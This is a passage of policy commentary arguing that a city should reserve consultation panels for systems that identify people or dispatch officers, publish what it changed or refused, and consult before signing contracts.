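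The city would do better to reserve panels for systems that identify people or send officers to them, and to provide a working telephone number and a deadline for replies for the rest. For each consultation, it could publish what people asked for, what it changed, what it refused and why. It should also hold the consultation before it signs a contract, while it can still drop the project cheaply. If a city has held 20 consultations and has never cancelled or substantially changed a project, residents have good reason not to attend the next one.
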